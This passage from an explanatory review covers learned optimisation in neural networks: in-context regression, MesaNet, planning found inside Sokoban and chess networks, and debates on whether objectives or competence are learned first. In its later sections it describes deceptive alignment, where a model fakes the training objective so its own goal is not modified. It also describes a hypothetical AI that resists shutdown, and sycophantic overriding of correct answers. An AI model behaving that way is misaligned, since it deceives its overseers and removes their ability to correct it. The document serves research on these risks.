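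The next-token experiments partly address this by showing that in-context learning can appear without direct practice, in transformers with softmax attention, and that it can reproduce at least one oddity of language models. But the sequences were still synthetic and numerical, and von Oswald and colleagues say that more work is needed outside such settings. The evidence on real language models conflicts, and the hypothesis remains unproven for them. Fu and colleagues cite one 2023 study that found that in-context learning behaves much like fine-tuning by gradient descent, and another that argued that real models do not learn in context this way.

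### The order in which in-context learning emerges

A network that acquires a learning algorithm in stages may have a different kind of competence midway through training than at the end. The 2022 experiments gave a hint of this. When the inputs and answers arrived as separate tokens, the first layer of a two-layer network learned to copy neighbouring tokens together before the network's performance jumped to the level of one step of gradient descent.

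More recent work describes the stages mathematically. In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) compare two ways of writing the same layer. If the key and query share a single matrix, the loss drops abruptly once, when the layer learns to learn in context. If they have separate matrices, as they do in practice, the loss falls in a series of steps with plateaus between them. They show that during these plateaus the layer performs regression on only some of the *principal components* of the inputs, the directions in which they vary most, and that it adds components as training goes on. Early in training, such a layer already solves a simplified version of the right problem. *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers* also traces staged learning to the way the input data vary, and uses measures based on this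 theory to explain sudden improvements in non-linear transformers.

How a layer learns also depends on its type of attention. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) studies how a layer learns to attend to the previous token, which the copying step requires, from different amounts of training data. With softmax attention, the loss drops suddenly at around 300 training examples. With linear attention, the loss falls quickly as examples are added, reaches a plateau and then declines slowly. These stages across amounts of data need not match the stages of a single training run.

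A network can also lose a general learning algorithm later in training. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on regression problems whose weights came from a fixed list. The lists ranged from one set of weights to 32,768, and in one case the number of sets was unlimited. Two strategies work well on this task. Ridge regression estimates the weights from the examples and works on new tasks. The other strategy is to memorise the list and work out which entry fits the examples.

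Suppose the list contains only the weights 2 and −1, and the network's input contains the pair (1, 0.9). With the noise level that Carroll and colleagues used, ridge regression estimates a weight of 0.8. The memorising strategy gives almost exactly 2, because 2 fits the pair better than −1 does. An estimate of 2 is better if the task comes from the list, but badly wrong for a new task with a weight of 0.9.

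For lists of intermediate length, the transformers first approached ridge regression and then moved towards memorising. Their error on new tasks therefore fell and then rose, while they kept improving on the training tasks. Carroll and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity that shifts during training, favouring ridge regression early because it is simpler and memorising later because its training loss is lower. A measure of the networks' complexity supported this explanation.

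Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, have since derived the exact training dynamics of a single linear attention layer trained on a limited number of examples. They link how memorisation and generalisation emerge to the curvature of the loss landscape.

These experiments always use squared error as the loss, so they can't show whether a model that could have acquired different objectives would acquire the right one first. They do show that a model can get worse at learning new tasks as training continues. A researcher who tested the transformers with intermediate lists only at the end of training would miss this decline.

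### MesaNet: an optimiser by design

*MESANET* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues at Google, 2025) builds an optimiser into a language model instead of relying on training to produce one. At every token, each "Mesa layer" finds the matrix that minimises the squared error in mapping the keys so far to their values, plus a penalty on large entries. It then applies this matrix to the current query. The layer can give older tokens less weight. It computes the matrix's output with the conjugate gradient method, a fast procedure for solving linear equations, and can run more iterations on harder inputs. Apart from the small effect of the penalty, such a layer would learn a weight of 2 from the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 6), whereas the layer with a fixed step size learned 4.

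MesaNet was trained on ordinary text at three sizes: 140 million, 440 million and 1 billion parameters. At each size, it had lower perplexity than both a transformer and several recent recurrent networks with the same overall design, meaning that it predicted text better. MesaNet is also a recurrent network, so it carries a memory of fixed size from token to token. Its extra accuracy requires more computation when it runs.

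MesaNet shows that solving a regression problem at every token helps to predict real language, which makes it more plausible that an ordinary transformer would benefit from learning to do something similar. But it isn't evidence that ordinary transformers learn this. MesaNet's designers wrote the solver and chose the squared error, so the solver is not a mesa-optimiser in the 2019 sense. Training determines only which keys, values and queries the solver works with. Nostalgebraist's objection applies here too, because nothing in the input can switch the layer to another loss.

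MesaNet was better on tokens early in a text, while transformers were better on later ones and at recalling details from the context. A transformer keeps all the earlier tokens available, whereas MesaNet compresses them into a fixed memory, so a transformer's processing of a long prompt is probably not just a less accurate version of MesaNet's regression.

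## Planning found inside trained networks

Unlike the regression networks, a network that plays a game must choose a series of actions, and its early moves limit what it can do later. This makes games a convenient place to look for planning.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a plan from a search. A plan is a sequence of future actions. A search generates several plans, which may be incomplete, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the plan with the highest value. A network might contain a plan without having searched for it, because good heuristics could produce it directly. Only a search needs a criterion for ranking plans, so that criterion is the natural place to look for a mesa-objective.

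The researchers require two things to show that a network has a plan and uses it. First, a simple probe must be able to read the network's future actions from its internal activity. Second, if the researchers alter that activity so that the probe reads a different plan, the network's behaviour must change to match.

### A Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four target squares in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level impossible to finish.

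In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues study an agent of a type that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is a recurrent network with three layers, which keep their internal state between moves and update it in three rounds, called "ticks", before every move. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. The agent has no built-in model of the game for simulating moves, and it learned only from reward, over 250 million moves.

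Bush and colleagues guessed that such an agent would plan square by square, and probed for two concepts: the direction from which the agent will next step onto a given square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Each concept has five values: up, down, left, right and never. A probe receives only the 32 numbers for one square in one layer and has just 160 parameters, so it has little capacity to compute a plan itself.

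On most squares the right answer is "never", so a probe that always gave this answer would look accurate. The researchers therefore used macro F1. For each of the five values, F1 combines the share of the probe's predictions of that value that are correct with the share of true cases that it finds. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the five scores, and its maximum is 1. Depending on the layer, the probes scored 0.80 to 0.86 for the agent's movements and 0.87 to 0.93 for the boxes. Baseline probes given the same square of the board, instead of the agent's state, scored 0.23 and 0.25.

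A baseline that receives only one square of the board is at a disadvantage. When the probes received a three-by-three patch, the baselines rose to 0.46 and 0.52, but the probes on the agent's state still scored far higher, at about 0.89 and 0.94. The larger patch improved the probes on the agent's state only slightly, which also suggests that the agent stores its plan for each square at that square.

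If we draw the probes' outputs on the board as arrows, they mostly form connected routes from boxes to targets, and often show a full solution within the first few moves. Some arrows are wrong or missing, but the network usually corrects them in later ticks.

### Changing the plan

To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to the agent's state at the squares along the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random patterns of similar size. They used 200 levels where the choice was between paths for the agent and 200 where it was between paths for a box.

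| Layer altered | Agent's path: probe pattern | Agent's path: random pattern | Box's route: probe pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns worked surprisingly often, and their success varied greatly between patterns, so some of an intervention's effect may come from simply disturbing the agent. But the probe patterns did much better in every case.

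Interventions can also help the agent. In another set of 200 levels, a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target lie at the far end. It is tempting to push the near box onto its target first, but this blocks the corridor for good. The agent failed all 200 levels unaided. When the researchers added the pattern for pushing the near box aside, or for stepping into the corridor, the agent could solve levels it otherwise failed.

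### From plan to search

Plans form in a way that looks like a search. Routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, until they meet. In one example, the agent's state first contained a short route for a box through a corridor. Pushing the box that way would have cut the agent off from another box, and a few ticks later a longer route had replaced the short one. When two boxes had routes to the same target, one of them was usually reassigned to a different target. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route after the level had started, a detour appeared. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in some levels but not others.

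These are selected examples, mostly from levels built for the purpose. Bush and colleagues also ran a more systematic test using corridors of different lengths. If plans grow backward from the end of the corridor, the agent should need more computation to discover that it must not block a longer corridor. They made the agent stand still for some steps at the start, which leaves the board unchanged but gives the network time to compute. The agent solved at least half of the levels without any of these "thinking steps" when corridors had length 2, but needed three to do so when they had length 14.

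In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues studied their own agent of the same type and were more doubtful. They confirmed that it had a plan, using a probe that predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. But they found no representation of how good each plan was, and the benefit of thinking time did not correlate with the number of positions that the standard search algorithm A* had to examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent did not search by comparing the values of several plans.

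*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, examined how the network's weights produce the plan. It found that the plan could be read without probes. Of the 96 numbers that the three layers store per square, 59 directly represent movement in particular directions. For example, a high value for "box moves right" at a square means that a box on that square will go right. Erasing what these 59 "path channels" had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%.

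The mechanism has several parts:

- Weights that respond to boxes and targets start short pieces of route next to them.
- Other weights extend each piece. If "right" is active on one square, they activate it on the next square to the right. A mirror-image set extends routes backward from the targets. Weaker connections let a route turn a corner.
- Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop a route. The same weights that extend routes also carry these negative values back along them, so a dead end erases the steps that led to it and another route can take over.
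- If two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins. In a level with two equally good routes, the researchers cut the connections between "down" and "right", and both routes stayed active.

This is much closer to the 2024 definition of search. The network holds competing partial plans at once, evidence about obstacles weakens some of them, and the strongest determines the move. Unlike a textbook search, it doesn't complete and score one plan before moving on to the next.

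### Does the agent have an objective?

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that their 2025 results settle whether mesa-optimisers that act in an environment can exist. They identify a planning process and a learned value function, by which they mean the strength of activity in the path channels. Targets strengthen this activity, obstacles weaken it, and the agent follows the route where it is strongest.

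They also compare this value function with the reward used in training. The agent loses 0.1 per step, so a faithful value function would rate a long route below a short one, but the activity in the path channels doesn't reflect length. The agent usually takes the shorter route anyway, because routes grow by a few squares per tick, so the shorter one connects first. The researchers use this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. The mismatch is harmless in ordinary play, but it is a clear example of a network whose behaviour nearly fits its reward even though the network doesn't represent part of that reward.

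It is less clear whether this is an objective in the 2019 sense. The same numbers both represent the route and rate it, so there is no separate description of the agent's goal that we could read or replace. The network's designers did build in an output that predicts future reward, but the researchers think it probably works by counting active squares in the path channels, which would mean it summarises the plan instead of selecting it.

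Bush and colleagues likewise infer the agent's goal from its plans, and take it to be connecting boxes to targets. When they remove the agent from the board, routes from boxes to targets still form, even though nothing is there to push the boxes. This is evidence that the process is directed at connecting the two, but the goal is still inferred from what the process does rather than read from inside the network. In Sokoban, then, researchers have found a plan and much of a search, but the objective exists only in how the search works.

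It is uncertain how widely this applies. Bush and colleagues report similar evidence from a network with a different design and preliminary evidence from a version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment. Sokoban is unusually well suited to searching from both ends of a route, because the start and finish are obvious.

### How plans emerge during training

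Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of their agent every million moves for the first 50 million of training. They trained new probes for each copy, because the concepts describe what the agent will do and its behaviour changes as it learns. They tested each copy on 1,000 levels of medium difficulty and counted how many more it could solve if it first stood still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks.

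The probe scores and the benefit from extra thinking steps rose together. The agent began to gain reliably from these steps only once its plans were well enough formed for the probes to detect. This was true in all three layers. Most of the rise in probe scores came early in training, although at 50 million moves the scores were still somewhat lower than in the finished agent.

Many things improve during the first fifth of training, so a correlation between two of them is weak evidence that they are connected. The researchers also measured, for each copy, how much better the plan predicted what the agent went on to do at the last of the 15 extra ticks than at the first. This improvement also appeared early in training, and copies whose plans improved more solved more additional levels. That makes the connection more convincing and suggests that the extra computation helps because the agent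 uses it to plan.

In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues followed a training run for longer. Most of the benefit from thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. On hard levels, the benefit grew a little more until about 200 million steps and then levelled off, while on medium levels it slowly declined. They suggest that the agent had become better at deciding for itself when it needed more time.

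At the start of some levels, the agent walks in a small circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. This pacing mostly gives it time to plan, though someone watching only the moves would probably take it for confusion. The plan in the agent's internal state is worse than usual when the circling begins and improves faster than usual during it. When the researchers forced the agent to stand still for six steps first, about three quarters of the early circling disappeared. When they trained new agents with a smaller penalty for waiting than for moving, waiting replaced much of the circling.

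These measurements show when the agent became able to plan, but they are weaker evidence of when it acquired the right objective. A probe scores well if it predicts what that copy of the agent will do, whether or not those actions are sensible. A copy with settled plans to push boxes to the wrong squares would therefore score higher than one that aimed for the right squares but kept changing its plans. To compare when the two developed, researchers would also have to check whether the routes in each copy's early plans already ended at targets.

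The finished agent's mistakes are more informative. Taufeeque and colleagues looked at levels that it solved with six thinking steps but failed without them. Without those steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. The reward favours pushing boxes onto targets, but the agent did so before its plan was long enough to show that this would block the rest of the level. This pattern fits an agent with a roughly right objective but too little competence.

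### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine that combines a neural network with an external tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search and studied the network that proposes moves. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it treats each of the 64 squares as a token. It receives one position and returns a probability for every legal move. Even without search, it has a rating of over 2600 on the website Lichess.

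Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network does not, assuming that simple heuristics are not enough to solve them. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook then delivers checkmate. The rook move is the third, counting both players' moves. If Leela looks ahead, information about the rook move should affect its choice of the first move. Jenner and colleagues present three kinds of evidence that it does.

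The first comes from activation patching. The researchers made a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece, that changed Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original position, but replaced its internal activity at one square in one layer with the activity from the altered position. At the square where the third move would land, replacing the activity in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Among the squares not involved in the first move, the third move or the alteration, the most influential one in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

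The second concerns how this information travels. One attention head often carries information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first, which Jenner and colleagues describe as moving it "backward in time". Setting that single connection to zero cut the log odds of the right move by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. Other heads follow how particular pieces move. Blocking these from using the piece's future position, for example the squares a rook would attack after its next move, had an effect of at least that size in 60% of the puzzles tested.

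The third is a probe that takes the landing square of the first move and predicts the landing square of the third move. It was right 92% of the time, against 15% for the same kind of probe trained on a network with random parameters. The 92% figure applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and that have a single best line, so it is not an estimate of how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games.

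Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play per puzzle, so they could not tell whether Leela compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined this using 609 puzzles in which Leela was almost equally likely to choose either of two first moves, A or B. Disrupting the landing square of the third move in line B often made Leela more likely to play A, and disrupting the one in line A often made it more likely to play B, as we would expect if the two continuations compete.

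Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though probes predicted the seventh poorly. The same head appears to handle later moves much as it handles the third, but only when they fit certain patterns, such as a capture on the square where a piece has just landed. The head matters most when checkmate is near. A general search procedure should depend less on such details, and Cruz concludes that the results could reflect either true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

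Leela is also weaker evidence than the Sokoban agent that search appears unprompted, because its developers trained it to reproduce the results of an external tree search, whereas the Sokoban agent received only reward. These experiments detected future moves in the network but did not identify an objective by which it selects one continuation over another. The network does have an output that estimates who will win, but its designers built that in too.

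### A solution found and then overridden

Evidence from the chess network Leela suggests that a network's look-ahead does not always determine its behaviour. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's final move-choosing step to the activity after each layer to see which move the network would play if it stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, including some checkmates in two, the right move was the top choice after a middle layer but not after the last one.

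They repeated the earlier tests on 8,648 such "forgotten" puzzles and found that look-ahead was working. The landing square of the third move was again unusually important, the same attention head carried information back from it, and probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In 97% of cases, the network's estimate of its chances of winning was higher after the right move than after the move it chose.

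In 87% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution the network rejected involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues measured how much the choices at each layer favoured features such as the safety of the player's own king, and found that the last layers shift towards safe play. They then altered the activity near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, which recovered the solutions to 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

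The recovery rate probably overstates how many of the network's failures come from suppressing a solution it had found. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change also solved about a third of those that the network had not solved at *any* layer, and so had no solution to uncover. Puzzles reward bold play, so a bolder network will do better on them whatever the cause of its mistakes. The changed network solved 519 puzzles that the original had failed, but failed 129 that the original had solved. The late layers are also generally very useful. In a tournament between versions of the network cut off at different depths, adding just the last layer raised the rating from 1670 to 2268.

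To check whether training would have favoured the network's wrong moves, the researchers ran the search that generates Leela's training targets on the forgotten puzzles. On average, the search put 93% of its weight on the right move, so training on these positions would have favoured the solution. They conclude that a preference for safety, sensible in most games, carries over to rare positions where it is wrong.

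In these positions, Leela looks ahead and contains a readable estimate of which move is better, yet plays the other move. A mesa-optimiser in the 2019 sense would not choose this way. A researcher who finds a search inside a network therefore cannot assume that the search decides what the network does, and a wrong answer does not prove that the network lacked the ability to find the right one.

It also makes a wrong objective harder to distinguish from a lack of competence. Someone who saw only Leela's moves in these puzzles might infer that it values safety above winning, since its mistakes so consistently favour safety. Looking inside the network suggests that it has a process that finds winning moves and a set of habits that sometimes outweighs that process. This resembles the mixture of heuristics and partial search that some researchers expected instead of a clean optimiser.

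### Planned words in a language model

The best-known evidence of planning in a language model comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". They found that internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, which then ended in "rabbit". A model that produces one token at a time could instead have looked for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

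To test this, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, and the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a different line that led up to that word. The planned word affected the words before it as well as the ending. This meets both requirements for a plan that the model uses, and the presence of two candidates at least hints at a choice between alternatives.

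The plan is still small, with a single target a few words ahead. The prompt set the task, and the experiment did not identify a lasting objective that the model brings to other tasks. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that such explanations hold only for the prompt the researchers examined, whereas their account of the Sokoban agent's weights applies to any level. They consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents, which appear to reason, internally optimise for a goal.

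Language models also appear to override answers they have already computed. Sandmann and colleagues cite Halawi and colleagues (2024), who found that when a prompt included false examples, the middle layers of language models contained right answers that later layers replaced. They also cite Wang and colleagues (2026), who report the same pattern with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. A language model that gives a bad answer may therefore have already computed a better one, which its output alone would not reveal.

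## Arguments about which is learned first, the objective or the competence

Researchers were arguing about which a model learns first, the right objective or the competence to pursue it, well before anyone tried to measure the answer. They usually ask which *generalises further*, meaning whether a model's competence or its objective is more likely to hold up in situations unlike those in training. That is a different question from which is learned first, but the answers are linked, because if the maze agent goes for red objects, it has become competent without acquiring the right objective.

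### Why competence might come first

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares argues that a model's capabilities generalise further than its alignment, which is whatever makes it pursue its developers' aims and accept their limits. Soares expects that some AI system will eventually master fields far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering, and calls this a "sharp left turn". Humans similarly landed on the Moon, although evolution had never selected them for rocket engineering.

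Soares argues that very different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to form accurate beliefs and make useful plans, much as many practical problems teach the same arithmetic. A system can therefore become generally competent from many starting points. Soares compares this to a well that systems slide into. He calls what the system optimises for a "free parameter" of the well, and argues that no similar well draws that parameter towards the developers' objective.

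Eliezer Yudkowsky, a colleague of Soares, makes the same point in a passage that Steven Byrnes quotes in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). When a system has a wrong belief, its predictions fail, and so "reality hits back". Nothing similar happens when its objective fits the training cases but differs from the intended objective elsewhere.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 post from the company Goodfire AI, illustrates this with two flaws that a model might pick up in training. The first is a habit of expecting the answer to any logarithm problem to start with a 2. When the model later simulates a bridge in a storm, the results make no sense, so it looks for the error and learns to ignore the habit. The second is a desire to make people dependent on it, which comes from training that was meant to make the model nice but also rewarded it for creating dependence.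 The model may notice this desire, but acting on it doesn't make any of its plans fail. Whether it drops the desire depends on its other desires, and it might just as well drop the niceness.

Soares imagines a company, OpenMind, that easily trains its AI to let certain people remove it from games and not to strip-mine in Minecraft. In this scenario, the system then becomes much more capable. What it learned about avoiding wishful thinking still works, because accurate beliefs help with any goal. But it is no longer willing to be shut down, because a system with almost any goal has a reason to keep running.

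The Goodfire post adds that competence is easier to train than the right objective. If developers mean to train a model on weather data and accidentally use the Spanish Wikipedia, the model still learns a lot. But an objective has to be the right one, and the right one may not get the best score. A model with human-like empathy might spend some of its computation considering whether solving ten million calculus problems is the best use of its time, and so score lower than a model with a stranger objective that simply solves them.

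These arguments depend on a model having an objective that is separate from its abilities and stays fixed while they improve. In a system made of overlapping heuristics, correcting the abilities could also change the objective, for better or worse. The arguments also depend on nobody correcting the objective after the model becomes capable. Users and developers might object to a model that makes people dependent on it, even if nothing in the physical world would correct that behaviour.

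The argument is also hard to test in advance. Soares says that a model's good answers to moral questions are not much evidence either way, and admits that people who are sceptical now are likely to stay sceptical until it is too late. Soares also says that a better technical understanding of intelligence, or seeing AI pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, could change this view.

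### Knowing the objective without adopting it

Hubinger and colleagues describe a more specific way for competence to develop first. They distinguish two ways a mesa-optimiser can come to contain the base objective. In *internalisation*, training changes the mesa-objective until it matches the base objective. In *modelling*, the model learns about the base objective as part of its knowledge of the world but keeps a different objective of its own, much as a spy knows what a loyal employee would do without wanting the company to succeed.

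A model whose objective differs from the base objective might still behave perfectly in training, to keep its own objective from being changed. "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls this *deceptive alignment* and gives the example of an agent that plays five rounds on a small grid. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the agent wants to reach corner B in as many rounds as possible. Training can change the agent only after each of the first two rounds. If the agent goes to B in either of them, training replaces its objective and it goes to A from then on, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both, it can go to B in the remaining three. An agent that knows these rules therefore does better by its own objective if it pretends to share the base objective for the first two rounds.

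Hubinger and colleagues list three conditions for this:

- The model's objective must extend across changes to its parameters. An agent that cares only about the current round has no reason to wait.
- The model must know that training is selecting it for some objective, and roughly what that objective is.
- It must expect the threat of modification to end at some point.

A model that partly pursues its own objective in training loses reward, so training keeps pushing it to change. This can end in one of three ways. The model may internalise the base objective, or its objective may come to "point to" its knowledge of the base objective, so that it pursues whatever it understands that objective to be. Or it may learn to pretend consistently that it has the base objective. In that case its own objective hardly affects what it does in training, so training puts little pressure on that objective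 to change, and it "crystallises".

The outcome may depend on whether a model works out the base objective before training replaces the model's own. Suppose a model already pretends to pursue the base objective but still makes mistakes because it has not fully worked out what that objective is. Each mistake gives the model information and also gives training a chance to correct the model's objective. If the model needs 50 more mistakes to work out the base objective and training needs 500 to replace the model's own, the model will learn to deceive consistently before its objective is replaced. Hubinger and colleagues think the model might well learn faster than training corrects it, since gradient descent changes the model only slightly after each mistake, while a model with memory between rounds could build on its earlier conclusions. After a failed deception, training might also improve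 the model's planning instead of correcting its objective, until its mistakes are no longer detectable.

Pretending takes extra computation, because the model has to keep looking for a chance to stop, and this also favours internalisation. But a model that can look up parts of the base objective in its surroundings doesn't have to store them, which makes it a shorter program. If gradient descent favours short running time over short program length, as Vendrov argued about search, deception becomes less likely. Hubinger and colleagues call their analysis speculative. The first condition is the most doubtful, and they say it is unclear when training would encourage an objective that extends across parameter changes.

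### Why the objective might come first

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues the opposite, that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about. Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, which learns from people's preferences to score answers. Millidge points out that the reward model is often a small component on top of the main network. If a few extra parameters are enough to judge answers, most of the difficulty must lie in producing them.

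Millidge gives several other reasons to think the objective is learned first. Checking a proof is generally easier than finding one. A system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can usually do fine by assuming it is bad, but caution won't get it to an outcome it is unsure how to reach. Text contains a great deal of discussion of human values, so a language model learns about them with almost no extra training. Children also know what they want long before they can get it.

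Byrnes argues that people have opinions about things that nobody can do yet. For example, someone with no idea how to make a super-plague can still be firmly against making one. If an AI learns such preferences from people, those preferences can still guide it when it becomes much more capable.

The analogy with proofs has limits. Checking that a program has no security holes can be harder than writing the program, and judging whether a plan will do more good than harm may require predicting most of its consequences. Millidge also concedes that a powerful model could find answers that a weaker reward model scores too highly.

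The example of children suggests a different conclusion from Millidge's, that an agent has some objective before it is competent, but not necessarily the right one. Children know what *they* want, which may not be what their parents want, and certainly isn't inclusive genetic fitness. Similarly, a language model's good moral judgements show that it can represent human values, but not that it pursues them. That requires the further step that Hubinger and colleagues call internalisation, and Millidge admits to not fully understanding how developers can instil values in an agent.

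An argument about timing partly fills this gap. To pretend in the grid example, the agent had to plan over several rounds. Millidge considers planning over long periods in the real world fundamentally harder than understanding what people value, and cites the struggles of AI agents at the time. Agents have since become much better at long tasks, but this doesn't refute the claim about order, because language models could discuss human values well before they could work alone for hours. If a model understands what its developers want before it can plan that far ahead, training can turn this understanding into an objective while the model still can't pretend. Some supporters of this argument therefore suggest putting examples of good values into the early training data.

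Hubinger and colleagues also think that a model must understand the base objective before its own objective can point to it. But they expect a model with this understanding to become deceptive if it meets the other conditions. The disagreement is therefore about whether a model already has a lasting objective of its own by the time it understands the base objective. Understanding the base objective early makes alignment easier if the model has no lasting objective yet, but makes deception easier if it does.

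People also disagree about which objective successful training would produce. In a discussion under *Will capabilities generalise more*, one person suggests that such training would produce a system that pursues positive feedback. The researcher TurnTrout disagrees, arguing that people value positive feedback to some extent but don't generally try to maximise it. Someone else replies that evolution may have been a weak optimiser.

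Byrnes traces much of the dispute to different assumptions about supervision. Millidge's argument works best if people can check a model's plans and correct it as new options arise. Soares imagines a system that produces ideas, picks out the good ones and builds on them without help, so it keeps entering situations it wasn't trained for.

Byrnes illustrates this with a fictional designer called Ev, who creates the first humans, gives them sensible drives such as a taste for sugar, and tests them in Africa 100,000 years ago. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games and people who take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. The drives had worked as she intended in the world where she tested them. AI developers can supervise their creations more closely than Ev did, but Byrnes doubts that closer supervision will be enough, partly because an AI can't run a company unless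 it can keep working out new things for itself.

### The hot mess theory

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023) disputes an assumption both sides share, that a capable system will pursue *something* consistently. The essay argues that people who fear a superintelligent AI with a slightly wrong goal assume it will be "supercoherent", or much more consistent in pursuing its goals than any person or institution. But humans are the most intelligent animals, and they constantly undermine their own plans. When a language model does something unexpected, it is rarely pursuing another clear goal, and a small change to the prompt may change what it does. The essay therefore proposes that systems become less coherent as they become more intelligent.

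Sohl-Dickstein tested whether experts share this view. He recruited fourteen acquaintances who had a PhD or were working towards one, and who had research experience in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them each listed entities of one kind: machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people or human institutions. Five participants, including one of the four who made the lists, then ranked all 60 entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. None of them knew the hypothesis, and each saw the entities in a different random order.

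When Sohl-Dickstein averaged the rankings, the entities rated more intelligent within each category were also rated less coherent. At the same level of estimated intelligence, the raters considered machine learning models far less coherent than living creatures.

The raters largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, perhaps because the question combined several ideas. It asked how well a single fixed goal explains an entity's behaviour, how consistent its goals are, and how far it avoids undermining itself. A person with many interests might score badly on the first and well on the last. Sohl-Dickstein also recognises that we may understand intelligent creatures less well. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone, but do more things whose purpose we can't see.

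The survey is therefore decent evidence of how a small group of researchers use the word "coherent", but weak evidence of how intelligent systems behave. The essay calls the results "suggestive rather than definitive". They also cannot show whether the objective or the competence is learned first, because nobody ranked the entities by whether they had the *right* goals.

A system can become more powerful even as it becomes less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that a system's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it uses coherently. If the total rises from 10 to 100 while the fraction falls from 0.8 to 0.4, effective capability rises from 8 to 40. One commenter in an online discussion of the essay recasts its argument as a syllogism: a stronger agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also more coherent, more intelligent creatures are less coherent,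 and therefore weaker agents are safe from stronger ones. The conclusion is false, because people have driven many less intelligent species to extinction. If more intelligent creatures are in fact less coherent, the first premise must be wrong.

### Optimisers and "measure zero"

Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, later gave a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a *dynamical system*, meaning that its state changes step by step according to a rule. They write that those that optimise a fixed loss have "measure zero" among all possible dynamical systems. A line has measure zero in a square because it has no area, so a random point in the square has zero probability of falling on the line.

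Exact optimisers can be extremely rare in a group of systems even if every system in the group is a good approximate optimiser. For example, suppose a system's state consists of two numbers, x and y, which change at the rates −x + ay and −y + bx. This is exact gradient descent on some loss only if a = b. If we choose a and b at random between −1 and 1, the probability that they are equal is zero. But for every such choice, the state moves steadily closer to a fixed target, the point (0, 0).

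Real models have far more than two dimensions. In their summary of the work, Hägele and colleagues say that the number of constraints a system must satisfy to make steady progress towards a goal often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. This would make even approximate optimisers rare among random systems.

The obvious reply is that developers don't choose systems at random. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical post from 2026, has the language model Claude Opus 4.5 make this reply. Claude points out that systems that write grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero, yet training produces them. In the comments, one of the paper's authors agreed and said this was the point. Nearly every property we want is rare, so developers have to work for all of them, and we shouldn't assume that reliable optimisation will appear without that work.

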